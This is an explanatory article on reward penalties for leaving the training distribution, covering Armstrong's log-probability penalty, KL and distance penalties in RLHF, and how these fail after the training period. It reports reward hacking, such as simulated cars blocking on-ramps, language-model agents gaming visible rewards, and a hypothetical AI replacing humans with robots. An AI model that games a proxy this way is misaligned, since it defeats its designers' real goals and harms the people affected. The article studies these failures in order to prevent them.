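# Reward penalties for leaving the training distribution, and what happens when the world changes after training

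## What is a distribution-shift penalty, and what is it for?

A distribution-shift penalty is a term that designers add to an AI system's reward so that the reward falls as the system's situation becomes less like those in its training. It is meant to protect things the designers care about but forgot to include in the reward. Since they cannot directly penalise the loss of something they forgot, they penalise unfamiliar situations in general and hope that most such losses would occur there.

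In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each combination of situation and action. For a cleaning robot, it might be one point per patch of dirt removed. A feature is a property of a situation that the agent's model represents, such as the date, a person's age or whether a vase is intact. The training distribution, Q, is how often each combination of feature values occurred in training. Suppose the robot trained on 1,000 scenes, all in houses by day, and the vase was intact in 999 of them. Then Q gives "house, day, intact vase" a probability of 0.999, "house, day, broken vase" 0.001, and "office at night" zero. The support of Q is the set of situations with probability above zero under Q, so the office at night is outside it.

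Deployment, the system's use after training, often departs from Q without anyone intending it. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men, which used university students as its healthy comparison group. A classifier could have separated the two groups by age or hormone levels alone, which would have been little use with real patients. A recommender that works all winter may keep suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. Statisticians can correct for some shifts by weighting each training example by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. Outside the support, the training probability is zero and the weight is infinite, so reweighting cannot supply information about situations that never occurred in training.

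### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The true reward is the one designers would give the agent if they could write it down, and the proxy reward is the one they give it instead. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, illustrate the difference with a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a good proxy. But when the cars were trained on average speed alone, they learned to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps stood still, and the median true reward fell to about −57,380, from about −2,280 under a policy modelled on human driving.

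Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues define it relative to a reference policy, where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions and the reference policy is one that is already trusted. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The correlation requirement rules out proxies that never had anything to do with the goal, and the comparison with the reference policy keeps merely mediocre results from counting as hacking.

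More capable systems still have this problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on frontier language models placed in small text-based grid worlds without training on the tasks. In several of these worlds, the models earned high visible reward while failing hidden safety objectives.

In the traffic case, the cars got their high score by stopping indefinitely on an on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. The optimiser had found a situation that was very rare under the reference policy, where higher speed no longer meant shorter commutes. A penalty on rare situations would have reduced the reward for blocking the on-ramp without anyone having to anticipate that behaviour.

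### Features that never varied

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a version of the penalty, which he named feature-preserving reward, that is built from the logarithm of Q. He gives a starker example, in which engineers train an AI to distinguish happy humans from sad ones and then reward it for the happy ones. The AI replaces the humans with humanoid robots. Everyone in the training data was human, whether happy or sad, so no learning method could work out from those examples alone that being human matters.

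This thought experiment assumes an AI with the power to replace people, but the gap in the data is ordinary. In any training set, many properties that nobody lists stay constant, such as the air being breathable and people having legal rights.

Indifference to a feature does not by itself explain why an agent would change it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens because variables trade off against each other. If a self-driving taxi's objective is only travel time, each reduction in passenger comfort saves a few seconds, so the taxi sacrifices as much comfort as it can. Changing the taxi's colour saves no time, so the colour stays the same. Russell's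 claim says "often" rather than "always" because the risk is to neglected features that the agent can sacrifice to improve its objective.

### When an omission must be costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Their model describes the state of the world as a list of numerical attributes, and raising any one of them always raises a human's utility. Raising an attribute also uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only some of these attributes, and the robot changes the world continuously until the proxy is as high as possible.

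Their running example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the recommender shifts resources towards the proxy, utility rises at first and can reach 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The recommender continues because the proxy is still rising, and stops when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

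Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on a proxy attribute and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster if the floors are tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it is. It assumes that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then, for any utility level, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below, provided that the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails. Diminishing returns, together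 with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition. The result does not depend on the optimisation algorithm.

It is less clear how far this result applies to real systems. Every attribute in the model draws on a common resource, but many things people care about do not compete with a given task. The theorem also concerns the limit of optimisation, and in the recommender example an agent that stopped early would have done good. NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, but its meta-review (2020) listed applicability to current real-world settings among its concerns.

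*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) later supports a similar conclusion from different premises. It measures, in bits, how much information a proxy carries about the true reward, and concludes that a sufficiently capable agent maximising the proxy will cause catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical. It also finds that a proxy with few bits can still do some good if the agent's capabilities are constrained tightly enough. A distribution-shift penalty limits what an agent has an incentive to do but not what it is able to do, so this second finding supports the penalty only by analogy.

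Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must not change any attribute its proxy utility function leaves out. If the proxy is the true utility function with the starting values of those attributes filled in, the two functions agree at every state the robot can reach, so any gain in proxy utility is an equal gain in true utility. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it shows clearly why someone would want to keep neglected attributes where they are.

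Holding the other attributes fixed prevents harm in the recommender example, but it also prevents improvement. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, their squares use up 98 of the 100 units. The remaining 2 allow at most 1 each for revenue and engagement, which are already at 1, so utility stays at 16 when 20 was possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the system can reach the best state if a human chooses again at each step which attributes may change while the others stay fixed. They also concede that it is hard for a robot to hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant. A distribution-shift penalty is one attempt to do this. It penalizes departures from the training distribution instead of banning them, and it relies on an estimate of that distribution because nobody can list all the attributes.

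### What the penalty compares the present with

"Unlike training" is only one reading of "unfamiliar", and designers have built penalties on two others.

Armstrong's version uses the training data itself. The less probable a situation was under Q, the larger the penalty, so a world of humanoid robots, which has zero probability under a training set of humans, receives a large penalty.

Other penalties depend on how far a policy's behaviour departs from that of a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the two policies' occupancy measures, meaning the share of time each policy spends in each state and action, with later moments discounted. Chatbot developers use a related method in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model optimises a reward learned from people's judgements of its answers. Too much optimisation produces nonsensical text, so the developers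 add a penalty that keeps the model's responses statistically close to those it gave before this stage.

The remaining kind of penalty, called an impact measure, compares the world with how it would have been without the agent. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give the AI the utility U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, R measures how far the AI has changed the world and μ sets the weight of that change. Their baseline is the range of worlds that would be likely if the AI had never been switched on. To give that alternative some probability, they imagine sending the start signal through a noisy wire that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would then compare the two cases on millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

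The choice of comparison matters as soon as something changes without the agent causing it. For example, no training example carried the date of the first January 1 after training ended, so a comparison with the training data counts that date as a departure. A comparison with the world without the agent finds no difference, because it is January 1 there too. If the comparison is with a reference policy, the result depends on whether the designers run that policy again in the new year or rely on old recordings of it.

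### Two measures of distance

A penalty also requires a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and two appear repeatedly in this literature. Both use the ratio of an outcome's current probability to its probability under the reference distribution. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, and chi-squared divergence is the average ratio minus one, with both averages taken over the current distribution.

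Say that under the reference a car at an on-ramp drives on 99% of the time and blocks the ramp 1% of the time, and that a new policy does each half the time. The ratio for blocking is 50, and for driving on about 0.5. KL divergence comes to about 1.6 and chi-squared divergence to about 24. Now let blocking be a hundred times rarer under the reference, at 0.01%, with the new policy unchanged:

| Blocking under the reference | Blocking under the new policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
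| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 1.6 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 3.9 | 2,499 |

The logarithm in KL divergence dampens the effect of rarity, so it little more than doubles while chi-squared divergence grows about a hundredfold. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore prefer chi-squared for preventing reward hacking. If the reference never blocks the ramp, both measures are infinite.

Neither formula accounts for why an outcome is rare. If a blocked on-ramp and a new calendar year have the same probability under the reference, they add the same amount to the penalty. Armstrong recognized this problem in his own proposal, which he thought was almost certainly too restrictive to use unchanged. If time is a feature, the penalty applies to everything the agent does after training ends. If everyone in the training set shares a characteristic, the penalty applies to anyone who lacks it. A medical system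 that finished training in December has to treat patients in January, some of them older than anyone in its data, and a penalty based only on rarity lowers its reward for treating them.

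## How does the penalty work as a formula?

Armstrong starts from a model of the world, scores each situation by how familiar it is, and combines that score with the reward from training. The scoring is straightforward, but his main rule for combining the two does not stop the humanoid robots in his own example. A simpler rule does, at least in theory.

### Scoring familiarity

Armstrong writes the model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features. E is the set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values for which the model is valid. Q assigns probabilities to those combinations, so it predicts some features from others. In a model of an ideal gas, F would contain pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E would cover ordinary temperatures and pressures, and Q would encode the gas law. When the reward comes from training, E and Q describe the training data.

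The familiarity score of a situation e is log Q(e), using natural logarithms. No probability exceeds 1, so the score never exceeds zero. A situation with probability 0.5 scores −0.69, one with probability 0.001 scores −6.9, and one with probability one in a billion scores −20.7. Each tenfold drop in probability lowers the score by 2.3 points. When two features vary independently, their probabilities multiply and their scores add, so a situation that is odd in two unrelated ways receives both penalties.

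Armstrong wants the score to keep the distribution of features similar to what it was in training, but an agent maximising log Q alone has a mild incentive to make the world more uniform than the training data. Suppose 60% of training scenes were by day and 40% by night. An agent that keeps to this mixture has an average log Q of −0.67, while one that arranges to work only by day gets a better average of −0.51. KL divergence gives the original mixture a penalty of zero and daytime only a penalty of 0.51, because it also rewards variety in the agent's own behaviour.

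### Multiplying by the shortfall

The combined reward in Armstrong's proposal is

(max R − R) · log Q

where R is the reward from training and max R is its highest value on the training situations. The first factor is the shortfall, or how far the current situation falls below the best reward seen in training.

The numbers below are invented for illustration, since Armstrong gives none. About half the people in training are happy (R = 1) and half are sad (R = 0). The reward function gives a humanoid robot the same reward as a happy human, and Q assigns the robot a probability of one in a billion. The last column shows a simpler rule that adds the score to the reward.

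| Situation | R | Q | (max R − R) · log Q | R + 0.1 · log Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy human | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Sad human | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.07 |
| Robot that scores as a happy human | 1 | 0.000000001 | 0 | −1.07 |
| Robot that scores above any human in training | 1.2 | 0.000000001 | +4.1 | −0.87 |

The product penalises improbable situations when the reward is below its maximum. A robot with R = 0.9 would get −2.1, well below the sad human. But the penalty shrinks as R approaches the maximum and disappears when R reaches it. The happy human and the robot both get zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the human, even though the penalty was meant to give it one. If Q gives the robot a probability of exactly zero, its combined reward is zero times minus infinity, which is undefined.

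The result is worse when R exceeds its training maximum. The shortfall is then negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the formula rewards improbability. A robot a billion times rarer would get about +8.3 instead of +4.1. A strong optimiser also tends to search for scores above any seen in training. Capping R at its training maximum would stop the formula from rewarding improbability, but the robot and the happy human would still tie.

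Armstrong offers the product as one definition among many and immediately says that it could be improved. These faults are in one formula and don't count against other ways of penalising improbable situations.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Armstrong also mentions an additive option, in which the agent gets R plus a constant α times a second term. In his text, that second term carries the same symbol as the product above. Read literally, the sum inherits both faults: with α = 0.1, the happy human and the ordinary robot tie at 1, and the high-scoring robot gets about 1.6. He may have meant the familiarity score itself, which gives

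R + a · log Q

with a as the weight of the penalty. This is the last column of the table, and it ranks both humans above both robots.

The sum also determines how much extra reward the agent needs to choose something unfamiliar. The log Q scores of a happy human and a robot differ by about 20, so the agent chooses the robot only if its extra reward is more than a times that difference. At a = 0.1, the robot would need an extra 2.0 points, but the high-scoring robot has only 0.2. Once a falls just below 0.01, 0.2 is enough, and the agent switches to robots.

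A large weight causes a different problem. Suppose the agent can make a sad person happy, but only in circumstances that occurred once in a thousand training examples. The gain in reward is 1 and the difference in log Q is about 6.2, so the agent leaves the person sad if the weight is above 0.16. A workable weight in this example lies between 0.01 and 0.16. But to find the lower limit, a designer would need to have thought of the robots already and know how much extra reward they offer.

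The same sum appears in the KL penalty that chatbot developers use. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard solution for a reward R with a KL penalty of weight β. The best policy multiplies each option's probability under the reference policy by exp(R/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Taking logarithms shows that this policy gives higher probability to options with a higher R + β · log Q, with the reference policy in place of Q. A KL-penalised agent therefore spreads its choices over many options, whereas an agent maximising the sum itself always picks the top one.

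With the numbers above, β = 0.1 leaves about 15 high-scoring robots for every billion happy humans. At β = 0.01 the two are almost equally common, and at 0.005 the robots outnumber the humans by hundreds of millions to one. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a large β generally penalises drift strongly, while a small one allows more aggressive optimisation of the reward. Judging by the toy numbers, the change from one to the other can be abrupt.

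No choice of weight corrects R itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL penalties a "last-resort hedge" that limits how far a policy can follow a flawed proxy but does not repair the proxy, and it argues for improving the reward signal directly. It also points to developers who dropped the KL term when training models to reason because they considered large departures from the initial model acceptable if they improved the reasoning. The argument seems right, but it is less help to a designer who does not know what the reward has left out.

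### Grouping situations and setting a floor

Armstrong suggests two fixes for log Q. The first is to coarse-grain the features, which means grouping similar situations and scoring the group. For example, if a medical system trained on 1,000 patients records age in days and weight in grams, almost any new patient will have a combination of values that never occurred in training. If it records only age by decade, and 150 of the 1,000 patients were in their forties, a new patient aged 47 belongs to a group with probability 0.15 and scores log 0.15, or about −1.9.

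Grouping matters even more for continuous quantities, where Q is a density, which can exceed 1, and not a probability. If body temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees Celsius, its density at the average temperature is about 1.33, and the logarithm is +0.29. In the product formula, a sad person at that temperature scores +0.29 and a happy one scores zero, so the agent would prefer people to be sad. The additive formula avoids this fault, but it still depends on the scale the model uses for each quantity. For example, replacing a person's weight with its logarithm can change which of two people counts as more typical. Sorting values into fixed groups gives ordinary probabilities again.

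The groups can also be too coarse. If the only feature is "upright figure with a smiling face", robots and happy humans fall into the same group, so the penalty can't distinguish them. The grouping has to ignore differences that don't matter and keep the ones that do. Designers may find it easier to choose a sensible level of detail than to write a complete reward, but they still face part of the original problem when they choose the groups.

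Armstrong's other repair is a lower bound on the score. Without one, any situation that never occurred in training scores minus infinity, and no reward can outweigh the penalty. If the designers set the floor at −25 and a = 0.1, the penalty can never exceed 2.5 points. If R always lies between 0 and 1, the reward can't outweigh a penalty of that size. If R counts smiling faces, the agent can outweigh it with a few more faces. The penalty is also the same for every situation that would score below the floor. A house with an unfamiliar kind of carpet gets the same penalty as a house with robots in place of its family, if neither ever occurred in training. The same applies to every date after training, as the next section discusses.

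### Whose features, and how to estimate Q

So far the features have been ones that a person might list. *reward splintering for ai design* instead has the AI create and update its own features, and the designers assign only one of them, the reward. The designers then don't have to think of every feature, but the penalty protects only distinctions that the AI's model draws. If an AI learned to tell synthetic skin from human skin only after training, log Q would not flag the robots until the AI had gone back over its training data and worked out that everyone in it had human skin.

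Even with a fixed list of features, Q is hard to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and 1,000 training scenes can include at most 1,000 of them, so simple counting gives more than 99.9% of combinations a probability of zero. The smallest nonzero probability it can give is one in 1,000, so an estimate such as one in a billion has to come from assumptions about how the features relate to each other.

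Those assumptions can change the penalty a great deal. In the cleaning robot's 1,000 scenes, the vase was broken in one. Suppose the model has three features for the vase, which record whether it is intact, whether it stands upright and whether it can hold water. All three fail together in that one scene, so the correct probability is 0.001 and the score is −6.9. An estimator that treats the features as independent multiplies 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 and gets one in a billion, or a score of −20.7. The broken vase then gets as large a penalty as replacing a person with a robot, only because the model has three features for the vase. Overestimating Q is more dangerous, because an agent that maximises R + a · log Q gains from finding situations where the estimate is too high, just as it gains from finding errors in R.

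### Penalising distance in a learned space

One way to get around the estimation problem is to have a neural network compress each situation into a short list of numbers, then measure unfamiliarity using those numbers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots. As with the KL penalty, the reference is the starting model, the language model before reinforcement learning.

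The first step is to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The version used here, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and predicts the reward from that vector alone. Training pushes the vector to carry as much information as possible about people's preferences and as little as possible about everything else in the answer. This is a learned form of coarse-graining, so two answers that differ only in ways irrelevant to preference should have vectors that are close together. The usual KL penalty works on the probabilities of individual words or word fragments, so it can penalize a model for rewording an answer even when the new wording is no worse.

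Miao and colleagues then compute the average vector of the starting model's answers, along with the variances and covariances of its entries. From these they calculate each new answer's Mahalanobis distance from the average. With a single number, this is how many standard deviations the answer lies from the average. With several, it also accounts for how the numbers usually vary together. If height and weight normally rise together, a tall and very light person is far from the average even when neither value is extreme alone. During reinforcement learning, the model receives

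r − γ · D

where r is the predicted reward, D is the distance and γ is the weight of the penalty.

This is close to the additive version of Armstrong's formula. If the vectors follow a multidimensional bell curve, log Q equals a constant minus half of D squared. With 128 numbers per answer, estimating Q then requires 128 averages and 8,256 variances and covariances, far fewer values than estimating a probability for every combination would require. Miao and colleagues subtract D instead of half its square, so their penalty grows more slowly. Moving from a distance of 10 to 20 adds 10 units to the penalty before weighting, while half the square would add 150.

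The experiments tested the method on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, compared pairs of answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. For Llama2-7B, the table compares the distance penalty with no penalty and with a KL penalty, all using the same reward model. The columns show results for two sets of test questions, one about helpfulness and one about avoiding harm.

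| Distance penalty compared with | Helpfulness: win / tie / lose (%) | Harmlessness: win / tie / lose (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

Adding the distance penalty made little difference on helpfulness, where the new reward model had already removed visible reward hacking. It helped more on harmlessness, where some hacking remained. Compared with the KL penalty, the distance penalty had a large advantage on helpfulness and a small one on harmlessness. The KL penalty seems to have controlled hacking fairly well but held back more useful improvement than the distance penalty did. Miao and colleagues had tuned the KL weight by hand over eight values, so the baseline was tuned with some care.

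The results depended heavily on the space and the measure of distance. In InfoRM's space, answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking lay far from the starting model's answers, while normal answers stayed close. In the space of a standard reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking. Even in InfoRM's space, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily under straight-line distance, and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, did not separate them either. Hacking still appeared when the weight γ was below 0.1, and Miao and colleagues recommend 0.1 because higher values restrict the model more than necessary.

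The paper also gives a theoretical reason why a distance penalty should work. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and the preference data determine those weights only up to some margin of error. The further an answer lies from the data, the more its reward could be overestimated. Subtracting a multiple of the distance gives the lowest reward consistent with the data. The proof assumes that the compared answers came from the same distribution as the starting model's answers. Its last step, which measures distance from the average answer instead of from zero, is an adjustment that does not follow from the derivation.

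*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't use the bell curve. A second network, called a discriminator, compares the internal representations in the final layer of the model being trained with those of the reference model. The training penalty depends on how far apart the two distributions are, so the method doesn't need a formula for Q.

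Miao and colleagues' evidence covers known kinds of hacking. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was repetitive, overcautious or off the subject, and also judged overall quality. Armstrong's concern is with features that never varied in training. Such a feature cannot help predict which of two training answers people prefer, so nothing in InfoRM's training pushes the network to represent it. If every example involved humans, the vector might not encode the difference between a human and a robot, and swapping one for the other could leave the distance unchanged. The compression that makes Q easier to estimate may therefore remove the features that Armstrong's penalty was meant to preserve.

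## What happens once time moves past the training period?

Armstrong warned that his penalty fails if time is one of the features, but he did not work out how it would fail. That depends on how the designers estimate the probability of a date that has not happened yet. The four cases below are derived from his formula with invented numbers and are not published results. In all of them, training ran from day 1 to day 100, with the same number of scenes each day.

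Designers can't always avoid the problem by hiding the clock from the agent. An agent with a deadline should act differently with an hour left than with a week left, so reinforcement learning designers often add the time t to each state s, making it the pair (t, s). *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this technique and cites earlier work in which it improved performance.

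### Four ways to score a date after training

The simplest estimate of Q counts how often each date occurred. Days 1 to 100 each get a probability of 0.01, and every later day gets zero. On day 101, log Q is therefore minus infinity whatever the agent does. KL and chi-squared divergence are infinite for every policy too, so a guarantee that requires a finite divergence no longer applies. The agent can't rank its options, because each scores minus infinity and the difference between two such scores is undefined. If the designers give "switched off" a score of zero, that option beats all the others, and the agent switches itself off.

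A floor on the score removes the infinities. The table gives R + 0.1 · log Q with the floor of −25 and the weight of 0.1 from the earlier example. It assumes that happy humans appear in half the scenes on every training day, so a happy human on day 50 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

| Situation | Day 50 | Day 101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happy human | 0.47 | −1.5 |
| Robot that scores as a happy human | −1.5 | −1.5 |
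| Robot that scores above any human in training | −1.3 | −1.3 |

On day 101 every situation has probability zero, so every situation is at the floor and loses the same 2.5 points. Subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change their ranking, so the agent's choice depends only on R, the reward that the designers did not trust on its own. The agent prefers happy humans through the last day of training and high-scoring robots from the next day. The robots' totals are the same on both days, but the humans lose their advantage because they now get the same penalty as the robots.

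Designers would probably fit a smooth curve to the dates instead of counting them. A normal curve fitted to days 1 to 100 has a mean of 50.5 and a standard deviation of 28.9. If the penalty is set to zero at the mean, the penalty for any other date is half the square of its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The penalty is about 2.1 on day 110, 5.9 on day 150 and 103 on day 465, a year after training ended.

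These numbers matter when the agent can influence how long it works. Suppose the penalty depends on the date when the agent finishes a repair. A careful repair finishes on day 150 and gets a reward of 1, while a hasty one finishes on day 110 and gets 0.7. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the careful repair's net reward is 0.41 and the hasty one's is 0.49, so the agent chooses the hasty repair. Or suppose the agent gets one point for each day of work, and the weighted penalty is deducted daily until it stops. It works through day 179 and then stops for good, because from day 180 the daily deduction is more than one point.

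A new date can also be harmless. If Q treats the date as independent of everything else, log Q is the date's score plus the score of all the other features. Suppose the agent is choosing between the human and the robot on day 150, and the choice doesn't affect the date. Both options lose the same 5.9 points for the date, so the difference of about 20 between their other scores remains. In the floor example, every option also lost the same amount, but the constant replaced the rest of the score instead of being added to it. The date's probability must still be above zero, because otherwise both options would score negative infinity and the difference between them would be lost.

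The date cancels in the additive formula but not in Armstrong's product, (max R − R) · log Q, because the date's score is multiplied by each option's reward shortfall, max R − R. For example, a human might have R = 0.9 and a robot R = 0.95, with the same Q values as before (0.5 and one in a billion). With the middle of training as the baseline, the human scores −0.07 and the robot −1.04, so the agent prefers the human. On day 465 the date adds −103 to both logarithms, and the scores become −10.4 and −6.2. The agent now prefers the robot because its shortfall is smaller. As time passes, the product formula gives more weight to reward and relatively less to familiarity.

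The KL penalty that chatbot developers use largely avoids penalizing a model just because time has passed. It compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answer to the same prompt, so a new date in the prompt does not by itself add to the penalty. The date still matters if it changes which answers are good.

So a new date can make the penalty either stop the agent from doing useful work or stop affecting the agent's choices. The second failure is harder to notice. Users would complain on the first day about an agent that refused to act, but an agent at the floor keeps working, and a penalty of 2.5 points still appears in its logs at every step.

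### Matching future dates to past ones

The same problem of zero probability arises in evaluating recommender systems. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to predict how well a new recommendation policy will do next month, using records that an old policy produced last month. Reweighting the old records to match deployment fails because a future date has probability zero in them. Statisticians say the two periods have disjoint support, meaning that no situation, once labelled with its date, belongs to both.

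The method replaces the date with a coarser label, called a time feature, such as the day of the week, the month or the season. To predict next Monday, it keeps the records from past Mondays and gives each a weight of about 7 to make up for the discarded days. A regression model then estimates whatever the label misses. The label only needs to have occurred at least once in the old records, which the designers can ensure because they choose the labels.

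Finer labels capture more of the real differences between dates but leave fewer records to average over for each label. In a simulation where the rewards followed eight seasons, the prediction's systematic error fell as the number of labels rose to eight and then levelled off, while its random error rose gradually. When the seasons explained little of the reward, the method did about as well as methods that ignore time.

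Shimizu and colleagues also tested the method on records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. They trained policies on one month of the summer of 2020 and evaluated them on the next. The reward was watch time divided by video length. Their best version averaged 1.67, compared with 1.39 for an earlier forecasting method called Prognosticator and between 1.02 and 1.48 for methods that assume nothing changes. The standard deviations over ten runs were mostly around 0.6, so the ranking of methods with close scores isn't certain. The values are also estimates from old records, since nobody deployed the policies.

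The same substitution would fix how the penalty handles dates. With weekday labels, day 150 has a probability of about one in seven and scores about −1.9, the same as a training day. This is Armstrong's coarse-graining applied to time, and it has the same weakness. A Monday during a power cut gets the same label as any other Monday, so the label adds no penalty for the power cut. The label must also have occurred in training. If the hundred days began on January 1, a label for summer has probability zero, and the original problem returns in June. Designers could leave the date out of the penalty altogether, but other things usually change along with it.

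### Features that change along with the date

Prices, wages, language, weather and the condition of equipment all change over time, and an agent's model may represent any of them. These features cause more trouble than the date because they can differ between the agent's options on a given day.

Suppose an agent that hires temporary staff was trained when hourly pay averaged $20 with a standard deviation of $1, and three years later the going rate is $23. Under a normal curve, the log density of a $23 offer is 4.5 lower than that of a $20 offer. The penalty doesn't cancel out across the agent's options, because it can still offer $20, though few people will apply. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent will offer the going rate only if doing so brings in an extra 0.45 of reward. If pay keeps rising, so will the penalty for offering the going rate.

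Some changes reverse themselves. July weather is unfamiliar to an agent trained from January to April, but conditions are familiar again by the next January. A full year of training data would have covered both. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies environments that change gradually and can return to earlier conditions, without the agent being able to observe the underlying cause. Tyres, by contrast, keep wearing until someone replaces them, and prices seldom return to earlier levels. Collecting more past data helps less with changes like these.

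The penalty's effect also depends on whether the right response has changed. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change but each input still has the same right answer, from concept drift, where the same input now has a different right answer. A penalty on unfamiliar situations lowers the reward under covariate shift, even though the agent's old behaviour still works. Under pure concept drift, the situations look just as they did in training, so the penalty stays low although the old behaviour is now wrong.

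Medicine has many examples of concept drift, since new evidence can reverse the advice for the same patient. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises an evaluation of eight major language models on two medical benchmarks, MedRevQA and MedChangeQA. The models performed sharply worse on questions that needed up-to-date verdicts, often giving outdated answers because older literature dominated their training text. If one of these models served as the reference for a KL penalty, it would assign the current verdict a low probability compared with the outdated one, and the penalty would lower the reward for correct advice.

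### How much real data changes

Most of the available measurements are of predictive models, not agents with reward penalties. They show how much a model's accuracy falls on later data, which is related to, but not the same as, how improbable that data was under Q. They still give some idea of how quickly a training set goes out of date.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali et al., 2026) further trained six open language models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on web pages collected after their original training data ended, then tested them on questions drawn from daily news. On questions about events after the original cutoff, five of the six models improved, with an average gain of 0.043 on a score from 0 to 1. The updated models' advantage over the originals grew as the questions approached the present, as one would expect if the originals were steadily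 going out of date.

Only about 30 to 40% of the web addresses in the later collections were new. The rest had appeared in earlier collections, although the content of those pages might have changed. Öncel and colleagues think this overlap explains why five of the six models also improved on questions about events before the cutoff. The overlap also means that much of the world after training may still be close to the training data for a distribution-shift penalty that ignores the exact date.

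An update that improves a model's average accuracy can still make some of its correct answers wrong. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, updating OLMo2-7B changed its answers from wrong to right on 25.3% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%.

A language model's answers can reveal roughly when its training data ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asks models 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the news reported the events in question. It then estimates when a model's training data ended by looking for the date at which its accuracy changes abruptly.

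To study changes over decades, Holzinger and Colletti used 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained image classifiers on all the portraits up to a given year to predict each student's recorded sex, then tested them on later years. Accuracy in later years was between 7.1 and 13.9 percentage points lower than in the latest training period. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local details, were the most accurate models and lost the most, falling from about 93% to 79%. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to features that distinguished the sexes well in one period but stopped doing so as hairstyles, clothing and image quality changed.

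That finding may be a problem for penalties that use a learned space, such as the one Miao and colleagues built for chatbots. A network trained to find the features that best predict the reward in its training data may settle on ones that go out of date quickly. Later situations would then look far from training even where nothing important had changed. Coarser features would probably last longer but would miss more real differences. Nobody in these studies measured a penalty directly, so this is a guess from the classifiers' behaviour.

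The text datasets showed smaller or less obvious effects. When networks predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews, the average squared error of the worst-affected ones rose from about 0.70 to 0.82 on later reviews. Most models that sorted scientific abstracts from the preprint site arXiv by subject lost only about 3 points from a score near 98%. Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark that helped establish this kind of test, had found a drop of roughly 20% on a related task. Holzinger and Colletti think their models declined less because they all used a language model that had already learned much of the vocabulary.

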